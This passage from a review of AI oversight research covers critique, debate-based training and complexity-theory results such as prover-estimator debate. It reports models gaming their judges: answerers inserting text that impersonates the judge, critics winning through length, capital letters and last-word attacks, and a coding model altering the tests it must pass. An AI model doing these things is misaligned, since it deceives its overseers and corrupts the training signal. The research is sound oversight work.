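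Elasky and colleagues caution that, with five pairings, this is "a hypothesis well-supported within our experimental set", not a general law. The rule came from those same five pairings, so they cannot independently test it. Both conditions held in the three successes and failed in the other two, so the data cannot show whether either is enough alone, or whether both reflect more capable models. The figures for how often judges checked come from Claude Opus reading transcripts, and no person has verified its ratings.

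A better judge can also make the critic mostly unnecessary. When Elasky and colleagues gave the larger Qwen debates to a judge as strong as the debaters, the score rose from 0.69 to 0.81 under consultancy but stayed at about 0.84 under debate. Debate's advantage shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3, and with the simpler prompt it was no longer significant. A critic is therefore most useful when the developer doesn't have a strong judge it trusts.

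In the successful pairings, judges who saw the critic's opening scored within three points of the critic, so the developer could have trusted the critic without a judge and got nearly the same accuracy. The reason to keep a judge is to catch a critic that is dishonest or badly mistaken. These critics had no incentive to mislead, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well that protection works.

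Honest critics still made mistakes, mostly by missing flaws. They endorsed a wrong answer in 7% to 20% of cases. They objected to correct answers in 1% to 2% of logic puzzles and 3% to 11% of programming problems. A false account of what a program does can look convincing to a judge that cannot run the program. One critic traced a correct program but skipped the line that updates a counter, so it reported a failure. When the answerer pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated the same trace.

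### Training on critiques from a weaker model

If a critic has to be better than the judge, someone still has to supply a strong critic. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests the opposite arrangement, in which a weak model criticises a stronger one. The strong model uses the critique to revise its own answer, and nobody gives a verdict. It can therefore act on a vague hint such as "check the boundary case" and ignore bad advice.

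The first test involved no training. The strong model answered 83.8% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly at least once in 16 attempts. With a critique and a revision on each attempt, this rose to 90.4%. On a test of following detailed instructions, it rose from 77.8% to 90.8%.

Some of that improvement may come from the chance to revise rather than from the critique. Jin and colleagues also tried deliberately bad critiques, where possible using ones that had previously turned a right answer into a wrong one. These eliminated the gain on the science questions, which suggests that the content of the critique mattered there. But the model still reached 88.0% on the instruction test, so most of that gain did not depend on good critiques. A fair baseline would be to have the model revise without any critique.

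Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model so that it would no longer need the critic. At each round it answers questions, the weak model criticises the answers, and the strong model revises them. A filter keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant and useful. Training then minimises

$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\Big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\Big\|\, \pi'(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\Big)$$

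Here *x* is the question, *y*<sub>&lt;*t*</sub> is the original answer before word *t*, and *f* is the critique. The model in training, *π*, predicts the next word without the critique, and a frozen copy, *π′*, does so with it. KL measures how much the two predictions differ. Reducing this difference teaches the model to write as if it had already read the critique. This technique is called critique distillation.

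Accuracy on the instruction test rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On 121 science questions, it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the last of ten passes through the data. A developer would need held-out questions with known answers to know when to stop training.

The filter needs known answers too, because it keeps only critiques that lead to a correct revision. The method therefore doesn't yet show how to supervise work that nobody can grade. A developer with an answer key could use RLVR instead, and comparing the two methods would show whether the critiques add anything. A more relevant experiment for scalable oversight would replace the filter's answer key with a fallible judge and measure how much of the gain remains.

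### What a small team could settle now

Many of the open questions about critique are cheap to study. Once the answers were written, Elasky and colleagues spent between $2 and $91 per pairing to produce one critique and one verdict for every problem.

To find out which of the two conditions matters, a team could pair the gpt-oss judge, which tends to summarise, with a critic that is clearly stronger than the judge. If the verdicts improve, a strong critic is enough. If they don't, the team could tell the judge to name the check that would best settle the disagreement and carry it out before ruling. Elasky and colleagues suggest a prompt of this kind. The team could also test the rule properly on new pairings by writing down its predictions before running the debates.

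**Do the conditions hold on fuzzier tasks?** Elasky and colleagues hope that critics can expose a hidden assumption in a research proposal or a confounding factor in an experiment, but they tested neither. The annotated datasets from Recchia and colleagues, which include answers about surgery and law, are an intermediate step. The best models already match or beat the expert baselines on most of these datasets, so a team would need weaker models as judges. Tasks on which experts disagree are harder to test, because the test requires a sample of trusted verdicts. A team could start with cases on which several experts independently agree, though these may be the easiest.

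To test whether the judge can catch a bad critic, a team could instruct critics to invent a flaw in a fixed share of correct answers, or to stay silent about real ones, and measure how quickly the judge's accuracy falls. It should also test critics that reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Recchia and colleagues have 294 such arguments about computer programs. The best model they tested identified what was wrong in only 40% of them, and human experts did so in 26%.

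**How thorough should a critic be?** A team could train the same policy several times, each time with a different critic, from cautious to exhaustive, and use a hidden answer key to see which policy improves most. This would directly test the assumption that detecting more bugs leads to a better policy. The experiment was too expensive for McAleese and colleagues, but it is more affordable with small open models and a model as judge.

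**Do critics still help on long tasks?** CriticGPT reviewed short pieces of code, and OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* says that supervising future agents will require methods for long, complex tasks. To test this, a team could plant bugs that span several files, so that no single passage is wrong by itself, and see whether critics can find them and explain them to a judge.

Whichever question a team picks, it should check its answer key first. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, a widely used programming benchmark, debate seemed to make judges accept 90% of wrong answers, compared with 30% when they saw the answer alone. Elasky and colleagues traced this to the benchmark, finding problems in 57% of its tasks, most often instructions with more than one reasonable reading. If a program follows one reading and the tests enforce another, a judge who correctly accepts the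 program is marked wrong.

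## Debate as a training method

In debate, two models argue against each other in front of a judge, and training rewards the one that persuades the judge and penalizes the other. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way to train models on questions that are too hard for a person to judge directly.

### The game

A debate goes as follows:

1. Both players see the same question.
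2. Each player gives an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The players take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won.

The game is zero-sum, so whatever one player gains, the other loses.

Suppose Alice and Bob debate where to go on holiday in front of a judge. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one of them can say nothing more to change the judge's mind. The judge never has to compare every destination in the world, because Alice would have raised any decisive objection to Bali that she knew of. In the same way, a novice can tell which of two Go professionals won by counting the score, without understanding the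 moves.

Both debaters are usually copies of one model. They improve together, as Go programs do when they train by playing against themselves, but the judge does not improve. After training, the developer can drop the debate and use the model's answers alone.

The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, the best strategy for both players is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a photo of a cat that the judge cannot see. Alice says truthfully that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob, who claims the photo shows a dog, has to explain the green some other way and says it is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would continue above or below the rectangle. Each lie commits Bob to further claims, until the dispute narrows to a single pixel that Alice can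 reveal.

Players in this design can choose their own positions, unlike lawyers or competitive debaters. A player wins by exposing one flaw, even if the opponent made several other points. This keeps debates short, but it works badly when a conclusion rests on many weak pieces of evidence, because refuting one of them shows little. Irving and colleagues suggest making players state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the player overstated their confidence in it.

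They also worried that judges might believe whatever they already want to believe. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) supports a version of this worry. When people were unsure of an answer, language models persuaded them of false claims as easily as true ones. False claims did worse than true ones only when the person was already confident of the truth, and 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. These were conversations with a model rather than debates, so they don't show what would have happened if an opponent had challenged the false claims.

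The 2018 paper's only formal experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw just six pixels of each picture. With randomly chosen pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When two players took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. The players could not lie about a pixel, and they found their moves by search rather than training. The liar also had to name one false digit in advance. Without that rule, any mistake by the judge counted as a win for the liar, and the honest player won 74.4% of the time.

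### Experiments from 2022 to 2024

The next experiments mostly tested whether hearing a debate makes a judge more accurate. Many used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports that Parrish and colleagues tried one-turn and two-turn debates between people in 2022 and found no significant improvement. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate helped when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 debated instead.

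Khan, Hughes and colleagues got better results with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Only the debaters could read the text, and judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive.

Debaters could help the judge simply by quoting the hidden text, which may explain much of this success. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues therefore tested debate on nine tasks, most of them with nothing hidden from the judge. Debate beat consultancy on all nine, but where nothing was hidden, it was at best slightly better than letting the judge answer alone. The results were more encouraging when the models chose which answer to defend. A lone consultant convinced the judge equally often whether its answer was right or wrong, but when an opponent was present, the judge caught many more of the wrong answers.

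A few teams also trained the debaters. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) described a plan to train debaters by self-play, with a judge trained on questions with known answers. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) trained a model whose win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%. With training, debaters quoted more evidence, while models trained as consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more. According to Julian Michael's talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, debate was the only format in that study in which judges became significantly more accurate as the models got stronger.

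Arnesen and colleagues assigned each debater a side, so half the time they rewarded a debater for defending a wrong answer. They could measure the judge's accuracy, but not whether debate would teach a model to give better answers itself.

### The DeepMind experiment

Kenton and colleagues tested this in August 2026 by training the same Gemini policy that had hacked its judge under plain RLAIF, this time with an opponent.

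One policy plays both answerer and critic, with different instructions for each role. The answerer writes a solution to a competition-style mathematics problem, and the critic writes a critique of it. Each role can reason first, without the other role or the judge seeing that reasoning. The judge, the smaller Flash Lite model, reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the final answer is correct. The judge is frozen during training.

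The judge votes eight times on each exchange. The answerer's reward *r* is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic receives 1 − *r*. If six votes favour the answerer, it receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. In a longer version, the answerer writes a rebuttal before the judge votes, and the rebuttal earns the same reward as the solution.

When a debate has several turns, the algorithm also has to identify which turn was responsible for the reward. For each problem, it picks one turn at random and keeps a single version of the turns before it. It then generates several alternatives for the chosen turn, continues the debate from each one to a verdict, and compares the rewards. It bases the update only on the chosen turn.

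| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on fresh problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone (plain RLAIF) | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key (RLVR) | 77.3% |

The critic therefore recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points between plain RLAIF and the answer key, or about 45%.

These figures combine three runs without a critic, four with a critic, and one with the answer key. The team calculates a 99.9% probability that the critic raised the peak. They acknowledge that this is overconfident, because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent evidence.

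### Why a steady judge matters more than two points

Kenton and colleagues consider the higher peak less important than the critic's effect later in training. Without a critic, the judge became steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the policy's accuracy peaked and then fell. With a critic, the judge's performance held up for much longer, and the policy's accuracy held steady from about 40% of the way through training.

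A developer with no answer key cannot tell when to stop training. Stopping late without a critic leaves the developer with a policy well below 72.6%, but the drop is small with a critic. The critic is therefore worth more to that developer than the difference between the two peaks.

In the transcripts, the answerer trained without a critic learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written reviews shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the answerer still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but it did not develop the other tricks, and the judge kept checking its work step by step.

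A further experiment suggests why such tricks take over. With only a fifth of the training problems, learning from the answer key carried over to new problems much less well, while learning to score well with the judge carried over almost as well as before. A phrase that fools the judge on one problem probably fools it on most others, whereas a mathematical technique helps with only some. A few hackable problems could therefore corrupt a policy's behaviour on all the rest.

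This is also the main reason Kenton and colleagues expect debate to help with alignment. In their post about the experiment, they give the example of a coding model that earns reward by altering the tests it is supposed to pass. If that happens often enough, the model may learn more generally that the ends justify the means. A critic that exposes the altered tests removes the reward for altering them.

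Two simpler remedies did worse than plain RLAIF. In one, the judge chose the better of two solutions, and the policy hacked this setup faster. In the other, the policy had to write in short numbered steps, which lowered peak accuracy and still ended in hacking.

The team also tried telling the answerer to give wrong answers. At first it did, and sometimes revealed the instruction with remarks like "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training soon overrode the instruction, since solving the problem was an easier way to win, and accuracy peaked at about the usual level. They call this a mild test. A goal learned in earlier training may be much harder to remove than an instruction in a prompt.

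### Critics hack the judge too

In early runs with no limit on length, critiques grew longer and longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem. The judge tended to favour whoever wrote more, and the policy's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by penalising critiques over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. They think hacking by the critic is probably the default.

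Even with the limits, critics used bold type and capital letters and claimed that flaws were catastrophic and irrefutable. They also quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Early in training, critics often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end they rarely did. Critics told to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions behaved the same way as critics told to attack, because the reward was the same.

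The team can tolerate a dishonest critic because they discard it after training and keep only the answerer. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a case as strongly as possible regardless of the truth. Training with such a critic works as long as its arguments are stronger when its case is good. The word limit makes that less certain, because it may cut off the explanation a judge needs to understand a subtle error.

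A side experiment suggests that the critic could be better at recognizing whether a solution is right than at convincing the judge. The team froze the answerer and used the answer key to train the critic alone. The critic learned well when they rewarded it for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong, but slowly when they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. The judge may have changed its verdict too rarely, or its votes may have been too noisy for the critic to learn from.

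### Accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse

*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment with open models. A Qwen model with 30 billion parameters played both roles on the harder questions of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters was the judge. In the longer version of the game, the answerer wrote a rebuttal and the critic then gave the final reply.

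The answerer's accuracy rose throughout training and ended up, as the team had hoped, between that of a policy trained with the judge alone and one trained on the answer key. But after about 50 steps of the longer game, the judge's verdicts became much worse, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. Critics had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. Some first agreed that the solution looked correct, then denounced it in their final statement, when the answerer could no longer reply.

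The policy probably kept improving because the algorithm compares several attempts at the same problem, so only the differences between their rewards matter. Suppose the critic's long attacks leave the judge accepting 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. The judge then rejects most right answers, but they still get a higher average reward than wrong ones, so training favours them. Learning stops only when the verdict no longer depends on whether the answer is right. Something like this may have happened in Kenton and colleagues' runs without word limits, where the critic won almost regardless of the solution.

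Wells and colleagues note that their published curves come from one random seed and that they spent more effort on the prompts for debate than on those for the baseline. When they used a judge as strong as the debaters, the methods no longer clearly differed, because that judge could classify solutions almost perfectly from the start.

Several differences in set-up could explain why one judge held steady and the other did not. The Llama judge was small and easily swayed, while Flash Lite could reason at length. The Qwen critic could write up to 768 tokens (very roughly 550 words), several times the Gemini critic's limit. Kenton and colleagues also point out that the Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems. They think this left the policy less mathematics to learn, which is why Wells and colleagues had to handicap it by limiting its reasoning. Nobody has varied these factors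 one at a time.

### Does anyone need to train the critic?

Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, looked for a cheaper way to compare debate formats. Their team at the research group Arcadia Alignment did no training. For each question, they generated 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and had a weaker judge score every pair. Choosing the solutions and critiques with the best results for each side then imitates what training would do. In the ideal game, the answerer gives the solution *a* that does best against the most damaging critique *c*:

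$$\max_a \min_c J(a, c)$$

where *J* is the judge's confidence that the solution is correct. The team could strengthen either player separately by choosing from a larger number of samples, which is difficult to do cleanly in reinforcement learning.

One experiment, described in an online post, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both players on 28 questions about programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs in the Lean language. When the judge had no critic, selecting the programming solutions it rated highest lowered accuracy, a small-scale version of reward hacking. Adding a critic removed this effect, but choosing the most damaging critiques rather than ordinary ones made almost no further difference to accuracy on any of the three tasks. According to a follow-up comment on the post, averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques gave most of the benefit.

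One programming example shows that a critique can persuade a judge with a false calculation. The task was to find the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a tree. A wrong program used a formula that matched the sample case. One critique tested the formula on a tree with a centre and two leaves, miscalculated the true answer as 6, and concluded that the formula was right for that tree. The judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. Another critique used the same tree, calculated the true answer as 4, and brought the judge's confidence down to zero. The true answer is 5 (one step to the first leaf, one step back, and an average of three more to reach the other leaf), so the critique that persuaded the judge was right that the formula failed but gave the wrong number as proof.

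Kenton and colleagues report that in their early runs, frozen critics did no better than having no critic. They conclude that training the two players together is essential. If they are right, developers can't rely on a fixed critic, which would have avoided most of the difficulty of balancing the game.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues | Gould and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Competition mathematics | Easier competition mathematics | Code, puzzles, formal proofs |
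| How players improve | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | Choosing among samples |
| Main judge | Flash Lite, with reasoning | Llama 8B | Qwen 35B, one-word verdict |
| Effect of improving the critic | Essential, in early runs | Not tested separately | None detected |

The results may be compatible. Choosing among samples can only find behaviour that the model already shows occasionally. Reinforcement learning can develop a trick that the original model would almost never have produced, and train the model to use it on every problem. A fixed critic may be enough against ordinary mistakes but fail against an answerer that has learned over thousands of attempts how to get past it. Gould and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect tricks that work across questions, and that their samples are too small to rule out a modest benefit from better critics.

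A direct test would train the same policy under four conditions: no critic, a frozen critic, several frozen critiques with averaged scores, and a critic that learns. The test would have to run well past the point where plain RLAIF starts to fail. Wells and colleagues put the cost of a 100-step run at about $250, so three runs of each condition would cost around $3,000. That is less than most open questions about debate would cost to settle, and the answer would matter more than most to debate's design.

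### Balancing the game

Irving and colleagues wanted no player to profit from fooling the judge. In the newer games the critic can, because it earns 1 − *r* for attacking a solution even when the solution is right. The designers gave one player the role of critic because, when Wells and colleagues let both players propose solutions, the two often gave essentially the same one, then either agreed or argued about trivia. A dedicated critic guarantees a disagreement, but it has to argue dishonestly when the solution is correct. Letting the players draw did not solve this for Kenton and colleagues, whose early runs with draws did no better than plain RLAIF.

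Wells and colleagues suggest penalising the critic heavily when the answerer can show that a criticism is spurious. They also suggest having both players write their final statements at the same time, so that neither can save an attack for when the other can't reply. They don't know whether these changes would produce a stable game or whether critics would keep finding new tricks. A simpler check is possible on programming tasks, where the critic could name an input on which the program fails and the developer could run it.

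A stronger judge might remove the need for some of these rules. Wells and colleagues now think AI companies may want to use their best models as judges rather than older, weaker ones. Such a judge would be harder to fool, but developers would have to be able to trust their best model. They also need some trust in the debaters, because, as Kenton and colleagues point out, two models that already share bad goals could cooperate to fool the judge. Training by debate therefore has to start before models are inclined to do that.

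### Longer exchanges

Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals added nothing when the players were not trained, but left open whether rebuttals help during training. The DeepMind experiment suggests that this depends on the judge. Rebuttals did not help with the standard judge. The team then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than fifty words. This judge performed worst without a critic, better with one, and best when the answerer could also reply. With the rebuttal, the policy became nearly as accurate as with the standard judge and a critic.

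In these longer debates, critics invented quotations, and answerers replied with accusations and capital letters, yet the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. It is unclear whether the extra turn helped by adding information or by taking the last word away from the critic. In the game Wells and colleagues ran, the critic had the last word and the judge got worse. Comparing the longer format with one in which the critic answers the rebuttal would separate the two explanations.

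Gould and colleagues found that rebuttals raised accuracy on programming and puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs. For proofs, giving the answerer more room to think helped more than any amount of debate. Their method also quickly becomes expensive. With 20 rebuttals to each critique, one question took about 52,500 model calls and cost around $500.

Unlike the players in the cat example, the participants in these exchanges never narrow a dispute to one small point. Kenton and colleagues' judge has to decide whether the final answer is correct, so even after it finds a flaw in the reasoning, it may have to solve the problem itself. Gould and colleagues plan to study formats that reward players for splitting a problem into simpler claims. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports an early attempt to train models in a game of this kind, in which the players settled into degenerate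 strategies. The models had only a billion parameters, however, and may have been too weak to play.

### Tasks outside mathematics

All three experiments from 2026 used tasks with checkable answers, where debate is least needed. Persuasion may matter more when a critic can't point to a concrete error, such as a failing input or a wrong sum.

Kenton and colleagues propose training a small policy with a small judge on such tasks, then scoring the results with a much stronger model that takes no part in training. This is feasible now, but the policy could learn tricks that work on both judges. People could reduce that risk by reviewing the cases where the two judges disagree and a random sample of those where they agree.

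Code is a useful middle ground for studying debate because tests can check whether a program works, but not whether other programmers will be able to maintain it. A team could train on both qualities with a model as judge, then use hidden tests to see whether debate prevents reward hacking on whether the program works. Experienced programmers could rate how maintainable the code is.

Irving and colleagues suggested another experiment in 2018, using questions on which people's first answers are known to be biased. Researchers would have people judge after one statement, then after two or three, and see whether the bias shrinks as the debate gets longer. People would have had to play the debaters then, but today's language models could do it, and the experiment needs no training run.

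## What theory says about debate

Experiments can test debate only on problems that people can check. To find out what it could do on harder ones, researchers use computational complexity theory, a branch of mathematics that classifies problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. They replace the judge and the debaters with precisely defined computers and prove what the debate would achieve.

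### How a weak judge can settle a hard question

The judge in these proofs is a computer that must finish in *polynomial time*, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Doubling the question's length might multiply the running time by four or eight, but the judge never has time to try every combination of a long list of choices.

Such a judge can answer more questions if somebody gives it a proof. Suppose the question is whether 200 wedding guests can sit at 20 tables without putting any two enemies together. Finding a seating plan might take a very long search, but checking one is easy. Theorists call the class of problems with easily checked proofs NP.

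Irving and colleagues showed in 2018 that if two debaters both play optimally, a polynomial-time judge can answer any question in PSPACE. This class contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and theorists believe it is far larger than NP.

Suppose that a debate lasts 40 statements and that the speaker always chooses between two options. There are 2⁴⁰ possible debates, or about a trillion. Alice is in effect claiming that she can choose an opening statement, and then a response to each of Bob's replies, so that the judge eventually sees she is right, whatever Bob says. A judge working alone might have to consider a vast number of debates to check this. But if both players are perfect, the judge only has to read one, because Alice will have a good answer to everything Bob tries if her claim is true, and Bob will have an objection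 she cannot meet if it is false.

The judge doesn't have to read the whole debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a circuit with *s* logic gates can compute the answer, the judge needs to see at most log(*s*) + 3 bits of the transcript, or about 23 bits for a million gates.

All this depends on both debaters arguing optimally. Finding Bob's best objection may require a search through all trillion debates, and real questions have far more than 40 two-way choices. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, argue that no AI system is likely to be able to argue optimally, because no physical computer is likely to solve even the hardest NP problems efficiently. They expect AI systems to surpass people mainly by learning facts about the world that people have not learned. The 2018 result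 also does not cover whether training would produce good debaters, and it assumes that the judge makes no mistakes on the small questions that remain at the end.

### Obfuscated arguments

Limited debaters have a specific weakness, which Irving described in his interview with 80,000 Hours. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes ran debates between people about physics problems, in front of a judge who did not know the answers. Whenever she found a trick that let the dishonest debater win, she changed the rules to prevent it, but eventually she found one she couldn't prevent. The dishonest debater would give a long, complicated argument that sounded plausible but contained a mistake neither debater could locate. If the honest debater said there must be a flaw somewhere, the other could reply that anyone who knew of a flaw would be able to point to it.

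Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. For a small example, suppose Alice claims that 91 is prime. If it weren't, it would have a factor below 10, so she splits her claim into four:

- Neither 2 nor 3 divides 91.
- Neither 4 nor 5 divides 91.
- Neither 6 nor 7 divides 91.
- Neither 8 nor 9 divides 91.

Bob can show that 91 is not prime without knowing its factors. For any odd prime *p*, dividing 2<sup>*p*−1</sup> by *p* leaves a remainder of 1, but dividing 2<sup>90</sup> by 91 leaves 64. Both players now know that one of the four claims is false, but they cannot tell from the test which one.

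With 91, Bob can try the divisions and find that 7 works. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses an example from Barnes to explain what happens with larger numbers. Suppose the number is the product of two secret 300-digit primes. Alice splits the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob challenges one range, she splits it into ten again, and after about 300 rounds they reach a single number that the judge can check. A quick test still proves that the original number is not prime, but no known method lets an ordinary computer find its factors in a reasonable time, so Bob can only guess which range to challenge. His chance of guessing right 300 times in a row is about one in 10<sup>300</sup>, so Alice almost always wins, even though both players know her claim is false.

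In this example the judge could run the quick test too, but a scientific or legal argument may have no such shortcut. Irving says the problem could affect any scalable oversight method in which models explain their answers, not just debate.

### Doubly-efficient debate: write everything down

Alice cannot hide a flaw so easily if she has to write out the whole argument. This is the idea behind doubly-efficient debate, which Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras introduced in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). In its basic form, it works like this:

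1. Alice gives her answer and writes out every step behind it. Each step is small enough for a person to check.
2. Bob reads the steps and names one that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step. If it is wrong, Bob wins, and otherwise Alice wins.

If Alice's answer is wrong, at least one of her steps is wrong, and Bob can find it by checking them in order, so his work grows with the length of the argument rather than exponentially. The honest debater needs little more effort than it takes to solve the problem, and the amount of human judgment stays the same however long the argument is. A person could therefore provide the training signal for an entire legal contract by reading a small, fixed number of its sentences. In the example of the large number, Alice would have to write out around 10<sup>300</sup> divisions, so she could not make her argument.

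People do not always give the same answer to the same question, so the 2023 paper also covers judges whose answers are partly random. That version requires that small changes in how likely people are to give each answer affect the final result only slightly. The team wrote out its main theorem for random judges in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

The drawback is that Alice has to write so much. Brown-Cohen and his later co-authors give the example of a large change to a program. Alice would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Doubly-efficient debate therefore works only for problems whose full, checkable argument is short enough to write down.

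### Prover-estimator debate: admit that you don't know where the flaw is

In prover-estimator debate, the players can again focus on one small part of an argument, but Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, makes claims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns a small reward that depends on how far Bob's estimate supports her answer.
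2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims that together settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. The rules compare Bob's new probabilities with his old one. If they don't fit together and Alice correctly said which way he was wrong, she gains. If she got the direction wrong, she loses.
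5. Alice picks the subclaim that she thinks Bob has misjudged most, and they repeat the process from step 2.
6. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and the rules compare Bob's probability with this verdict.

With *k* rounds still to go, Alice's reward is

$$\rho^{-k} \cdot s \cdot (m - p)$$

and Bob's is the same amount with the opposite sign. Here *p* is Bob's earlier probability for the claim, and *s* is +1 if Alice called it too low, −1 if she called it too high and 0 if she accepted it. To get *m*, the rules draw a set of true and false subclaims at random from Bob's new probabilities. If those make the claim true, *m* is 1, and otherwise it is 0. In the last round, the person's verdict takes its place. The constant *ρ* makes later rounds count for more, so that an honest Alice who lost out early can make up for it when Bob is caught.

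Suppose Bob first gives a claim a probability of 0.9, Alice says this is too high, and his probabilities for the subclaims then imply only 0.6. On average, *m* − *p* is −0.3, so Alice gains 0.3 times the weight for that round.

Suppose that, in the example of the large number, neither player has any idea which of the ten ranges contains a factor. Bob says that the number is not prime, that exactly one of Alice's ten claims is false, and that each has a 90% chance of being true. These estimates are consistent. Whichever range Alice picks probably contains no factor, so Bob is off by only 0.1. If she splits that range into ten again, he gives each part a 99% chance of containing no factor and is off by 0.01. Alice can never find a large mistake in his estimates, so she earns almost nothing for her false claim.

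Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things about the game. If Alice answers honestly, knows the truth of all her subclaims and uses a stable argument (a condition explained below), she earns at least *ρ*<sup>−(*d*+1)</sup> on average, whatever Bob does. Here *d* is the depth of the debate. They also prove that for any strategy Alice chooses, there is a strategy for Bob that limits her average reward to

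$$\Pr(\text{Alice's answer is right}) \cdot \rho^{-(d+1)} + \eta$$

where *η* can be made small by giving Bob more computing power. Leaving *η* aside, an Alice who is right on 80% of questions earns at most 80% of what honesty guarantees. Her best strategy is therefore to be right almost all the time, and a developer could tell from her average reward whether training had worked.

The computing power Bob needs depends on how many subclaims, *q*, Alice uses in each round. One factor in the bound is 2<sup>3*q*</sup>, which is 64 for two subclaims but about a billion for ten, so the theorem is useful only if Alice splits claims into a few parts at a time. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not how to train one. It constructs him with a procedure that nobody could run, because each step requires the true answers.

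### Why the argument has to be stable

Bob's cautious strategy works just as well against an honest Alice with a delicate argument. Suppose her conclusion depends on 100 steps, all of them correct. A dishonest Bob can say that the conclusion is false, that exactly one of the steps is wrong, and that each has a 99% chance of being right. His estimates are consistent with each other, and each is off by only one percentage point, so Alice can gain very little by challenging any of them. The judge can't distinguish this case from an obfuscated argument, so the protocol rejects both.

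The stability condition excludes arguments whose conclusions are too sensitive to errors in their subclaims. Suppose each subclaim has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong. An argument is *ρ*-stable if its conclusion then has a probability of at most *ρε* of changing, however the errors are combined. A low *ρ* means the conclusion can survive a few errors.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a claim that is true if most of the 99 papers on a subject support it. Each subclaim is that one of the papers is sound and supports the claim.

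| Argument | Errors needed to overturn it | *ρ* |
|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support the claim | 17 of the 66 | about 4 |
| 50 of 99 papers support the claim | 1 of the 50 | 50 |
| 99 steps must all be correct | 1 of the 99 | 99 |

A long mathematical proof can fail because of a single wrong step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use debate for evidence that people have to weigh. They also argue that people should distrust any argument that rests on fuzzy judgments and collapses if one of them is slightly off. That seems right for empirical questions, but UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* points out that most real arguments have at least one unstable point. For example, a debater may restate the question before presenting evidence, and if the restatement is wrong, all the evidence that follows is irrelevant.

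Without stability, a true argument may lose but a false one still can't win, so the stability condition limits the protocol's usefulness but not its safety.

An early version of the prover-estimator paper defined stability differently, which led to an error in the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the revised paper of July 2026 includes them as authors.

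### Simpler protocols in 2026

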